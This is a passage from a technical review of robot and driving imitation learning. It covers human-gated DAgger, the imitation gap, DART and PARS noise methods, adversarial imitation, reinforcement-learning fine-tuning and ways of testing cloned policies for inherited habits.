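Labelling a drive is awkward because people have to show how they would steer without controlling the car, and they normally steer by watching how the car responds. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that randomly switching control between the person and the policy doesn't solve this. The car then responds to the person only part of the time, which feels like a lag in the steering, and people may change how they drive to compensate.

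In human-gated DAgger, a person watches the cloned policy drive, takes the wheel when it gets into trouble, and hands back control once the car is safe. Only the recovery, during which the person has full control, goes into the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Ordinary cloning, DAgger and human-gated DAgger all started from the same clone, trained on 10,000 recorded actions, and then received more data from the driver. In about a kilometre of testing, the policy trained by ordinary cloning left the road six times and collided once. DAgger's policy left the road once and collided once, while the human-gated policy did neither. The researchers warn that the test was too short for firm conclusions, but they found the same ranking in simulation. DAgger also became unstable in later rounds of the simulation, as the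 clone took more control. *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Human-Driven Dynamic Dataset Augmentation* (2022) reports better and more human-like behaviour from a similar scheme in a simulator.

Human intervention works only if the person notices a problem early enough to take over, which rules out very fast tasks. People also have little reason to intervene when a cloned policy does something odd but harmless, so this method probably leaves many small habits uncorrected.

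### When the expert knows something the clone can't

More labels don't help if the expert acts on information the clone can't observe. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves that the clone then learns an average of the expert's behaviour over that hidden information, whichever situations the labels come from. Labelling the clone's own situations instead of the expert's changes the weights in this average, but doesn't give the clone the missing information.

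Their example is a corridor with a goal at one end. The expert knows which end and walks straight there. Suppose that each end is 10 steps away and the clone can see only one step ahead. In the middle of the corridor, half the expert's labels are "left" and half are "right", so the clone wanders at random until it sees an end. On average, it takes 81 steps to see an end and another 10 to reach the goal. A sensible searcher would walk towards one end and turn back on seeing that the goal wasn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The labels never show this search, because the expert already knows where the goal is.

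Labels help once the clone has gathered information, as with Swamy and colleagues' policies with memory, but they don't teach it to gather information efficiently.

One remedy is to hide the fact from the expert as well as the clone. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, a 2025 paper on robot manipulation and video games, restricts what the demonstrators know about the task, so that they have to explore and their recordings show how to do it. An expert who could see only one step ahead in the corridor would demonstrate the search. Another remedy is to give the clone more information. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) gives a robot its own past observations and a plan computed from the initial scene.

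Weihs and colleagues use a reward instead. They train an auxiliary policy by imitation alone and check where it can reproduce the expert's action from what the clone observes. The main policy's loss in situation s is

w(s) × imitation loss + (1 − w(s)) × reward-based loss

where w(s) is close to 1 if the auxiliary policy agrees with the expert and close to 0 if it doesn't. In the corridor, the clone would learn to search from the reward and copy the expert only once the goal was in view. Across a set of simulated tasks, this method did better than imitation or reward alone, and better than using them one after the other. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) replaces the measured reward with prior beliefs about what the reward might be, which avoids having to measure it but makes the result depend on those beliefs.

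### Disturbing the expert during recording

Adding noise to the expert's commands while recording the intended ones shows the clone how to recover from errors, without putting an unfinished clone in control. The noise is hard to choose because it must be strong enough for the recordings to cover the situations the clone will reach, but weak enough that the expert can still do the task.

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, match the noise to the clone's own errors. These depend on data that nobody has collected yet, so they work in rounds. They train a clone on the first demonstrations, measure its errors on recordings it has not seen, and set the noise for the next demonstrations. For a single action, such as a steering angle, the variance of the noise is

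σ² = average of (clone's action − expert's action)²

For a robot with several joints, the method also measures which errors tend to occur together, so that the noise pushes the robot the way the clone's errors would. Researchers can then scale up the noise, because a clone usually errs more in rollouts than on recordings. If a clone's steering is typically 2 degrees off and they triple the variance, the noise is typically about 3.5 degrees.

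Four people used DART to teach a robot to push groceries aside and reach a mustard bottle. Each recorded 10 demonstrations without noise and then 30 more under each condition. The robot succeeded in 49% of attempts without noise, 79% with the variance tripled, and 72% with the variance six times as large. The larger noise may have begun to interfere with the demonstrators, but the drop from 79% could easily be due to chance.

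DART also matched DAgger on four simulated walking and running tasks. During data collection with a simulated humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, while DAgger's clones earned over 80% less than the expert. A real humanoid controlled by those clones would have fallen many times. Noise of a fixed size in every direction did poorly in these tests. However, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues' results with a single round of noisy recording suggest that careful tuning may not always be necessary.

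Laskey and colleagues point out that noise does not help when the clone can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data. Noise also covers only situations near the expert's path, and it does not address habits or missing information.

### Disturbing the recordings afterwards

Pomerleau could calculate the right steering for ALVINN's shifted camera images because he knew exactly how far he had shifted them. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (Park and Lee, 2026) applies a similar idea to policies that predict action chunks, using 51 simulated robot-arm tasks with 100 demonstrations each.

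Park and Lee first tried six methods that choose one action at a time. Ordinary cloning succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, four methods meant to make clones more robust succeeded in 0.8% to 1.7%, and the sixth, Stable-BC, did best at 9.8%. They attribute these low success rates to compounding error, but did not test other explanations. The demonstrations followed a planned path, so the clones may also have failed because they had no memory of the plan, which is why Park and Levine's memoryless clones failed.

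Park and Lee's own method, PARS, works with policies that predict 20 actions from each observation. During training, it alters the robot's reported joint positions slightly, as if the arm had strayed. The last ten predicted steps must still rejoin the recorded path, but the first ten have no target, which leaves the arm free to find its way back:

L = ℓ(f(o), a) + λ ℓ(f(õ)₁₁₋₂₀, a₁₁₋₂₀)

Here f(o) is the predicted sequence, a the recorded one, õ the altered observation, ℓ the error and λ the weight of the second term. The usual way of adding input noise keeps all 20 recorded actions as the target, which mainly teaches the clone to ignore the noise.

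| Policy | Without PARS | With PARS | Usual input noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow policy | 58.0% | 66.9% | 60.0% |
| Streaming flow policy | 49.8% | 61.6% | 46.7% |
| Transformer policy | 57.4% | 67.7% | 59.3% |
| ACT | 58.8% | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 47.6% | 56.0% | 46.2% |
| Diffusion Policy with filtering (KDPE) | 53.5% | 60.2% | 56.7% |

These gains of 7 to 12 percentage points are probably somewhat overstated. Park and Lee report the best PARS setting for each task, with 50 attempts per task. If they chose the setting using those same attempts, luck alone would raise the reported success rate. With a true success rate of 60%, picking the better of two equally good settings adds about 4 points on average, and picking the best of three adds about 6.

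Another of their tests gives better evidence that PARS teaches recovery. They took situations in which an ordinary policy had strayed and measured the distance from each predicted step to the nearest demonstrated position. Without PARS, this distance generally grew over the 20 steps. With PARS, it shrank for four of the six policies and grew less for the two based on Diffusion Policy.

PARS therefore gives policies some ability to recover without new recordings. Its disturbances affect only the robot's joints and gripper, where how to recover is fairly obvious. If the robot knocks over a cup, neither the old recordings nor the shifted joint positions show what to do. Park and Lee also tested PARS only in simulation, without camera images.

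### Practice scored by resemblance

A clone can also practise without an expert available if something else scores its behaviour. In adversarial imitation, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the clone's, and the clone scores higher when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* describes the best-known version, GAIL, as matching how often the expert is in each situation and takes each action there.

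If d_E is the share of steps on which the expert is in a certain situation and takes a certain action, and d_C is the clone's share, the best possible discriminator outputs

D = d_E / (d_E + d_C)

Suppose a driver spends one frame in 10,000 stopped at a green light and the clone spends half its time there. D is then about 0.0002, so the clone gets a very low score for waiting. Ordinary cloning gives those frames little weight because they are rare, but here they matter because the clone waits far more often than the driver.

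This method can need many runs, as it did in one of de Haan and colleagues' tasks. It also rewards the clone for keeping the expert's habits, because dropping them would make it easier to tell apart from the expert. The discriminator may also rely on irrelevant differences. *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (2021) deals with learners that only have images of an expert whose body and surroundings may differ from their own. A discriminator could recognise such a learner by the colour of its arm, however well it did the task.

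### Practice with a reward

Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely if they lead to more reward. Starting from a cloned policy helps because a robot that moves at random may never complete the task and so never earn a reward.

Tests on real robots show that the gains can be large. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, a 2026 paper, uses a clone to estimate how much reward each action is likely to bring, then continues training on the robot. Success rose from 70% to 100% at inserting a peg, from 20% to 75% at assembling pipes and from 35% to 70% at collecting parts in a tray. Each figure comes from 20 attempts with the best version of the policy. Training on the robot can also fail completely, as another reinforcement learning method reached 95% on the peg but 0% on both other tasks.

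In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), the feedback came from a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's camera will show. The average success rate on four real tasks rose from 43.4% after imitation to 75.1%.

Other results are less encouraging. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) describes a robot that moves chess pieces. Clones succeeded in 32% of attempts after 1,000 demonstrations and 60% after 10,000. Adding an equal number of the clone's own runs did not improve success beyond chance, even when the researchers kept only the successful ones. Four attempts to train a small network by reinforcement learning to adjust the clone's movements also failed to improve success. Corrections helped on one test schedule and hurt on another.

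Retraining each clone on its own successful runs may have achieved so little because those runs mostly repeat what the clone already does. Douglas and colleagues' proof that a model improves by retraining on its own successes also relies on many rounds of retraining, and each clone here had only one.

The starting clone matters too, since a reward can reinforce only actions that the robot tries. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) compares an ordinary clone with one that keeps a wider range of actions. After 100 practice runs at putting toy corn in a pot, the ordinary clone's success rate had improved by 10% and the other's by 30%.

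Cloning first can be worse than not cloning. Weihs and colleagues imagine several doors, one of which opens with a code and always gives a reward of 1. One of the others hides a reward of 2, and the rest hide a penalty of 2. The expert knows where the reward of 2 is, so it never enters the code. With four doors, its clone picks among the three unlocked ones at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average. To do better, the clone has to stop copying the expert and then find the code by chance.

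### Do inherited habits disappear?

Whether practice removes a habit depends on whether the habit lowers the reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 for finishing, and each step of delay reduces the reward's value by 1%. The 84-frame pause at the start of Cowling's demonstrations would then cut it to 0.43, so training would favour a prompt start. If the robot earns the same reward whenever it finishes within the time limit, the pause does not reduce it, so training does not favour removing the pause. A clone that never starts earns nothing under either scheme, so it has no success to learn from.

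Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can reduce hesitation. In *Achieve What You Imagined*, successful attempts became shorter on average after this training. On one task, the typical attempt took as long as before, but fewer attempts were long and hesitant. But the comparison leaves out failed attempts, and the hesitation may not have come from the demonstrators.

Cloned policies seem to keep the operator's slow pace unless further training corrects it. *SpeedAug* (2025) notes that most reinforcement learning for such policies has aimed at success instead of speed. It trains the clone at several tempos and then uses reinforcement learning to make it faster. *SpeedTuning* (2026) leaves the clone unchanged and trains a second policy to set its speed.

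A reward can also create faults that no demonstrator had. *ReinforceGen* (2025) splits a task into stages and fine-tunes each one by reinforcement learning. In one version, the policy became almost perfect at grasping in simulation, but its success in the next stage fell drastically, and it did worse on the real robot. It had presumably learned grasps that earned the reward but left the object badly placed for the next stage. Training the rule that decides when a stage is finished reduced the problem, and the full method succeeded in 70% of 20 attempts on the real robot, 2.8 times the rate of the cloned policy.

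### Finding unwanted behaviour before it matters

Checking whether a remedy has worked means letting the clone act, preferably from places the expert would avoid.

Kelly and colleagues ran such a test in simulation. They trained several networks on the same data and used the disagreement between their outputs as a measure of uncertainty. They set the threshold between safe and unsafe levels using the moments when the driver had taken over during training. They then started the car at odd angles and positions. It had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when its initial uncertainty was below the threshold and 7.5 when it was above. This measure can therefore warn of unfamiliar situations, but it may miss a shared mistake, because the networks will agree if they have all learned to brake when the dashboard light is on.

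Detecting rare faults takes many rollouts. A fault that occurs in 1% of rollouts has a 5% chance of never appearing in 300 of them, but many robot studies run only 20 per task.

Testers can expose a policy's reliance on the wrong cue by changing one cue at a time, as in Lee's swap tests on the drone. They could switch on the brake light and leave everything else unchanged. The test detects reliance only on the cues they list, and a clone that loses one shortcut may switch to another that isn't on the list.

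Fresh expert actions can then show how much of the trouble comes from drift. Laskey and colleagues split the clone's disagreement with the expert into two parts:

disagreement in the clone's situations = disagreement in the expert's situations + shift

If a clone disagrees with the expert on 2% of steps in recorded situations and 30% in its own, the shift in situations accounts for 28 percentage points, and labels or noise should help. If the figures are 20% and 22%, the clone never learned the expert's rule, and the trainers should look for a missing sensor or a network that is too small. Weihs and colleagues' auxiliary policy can help tell these apart, since it shows where the expert's action is hard to predict from the clone's observations.

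To find habits that a policy has inherited from the expert, evaluators need to measure its behaviour against the task, for example by counting the seconds a robot stands still with nothing to wait for. Comparing the policy with the expert can't reveal these habits, because the expert has them too.
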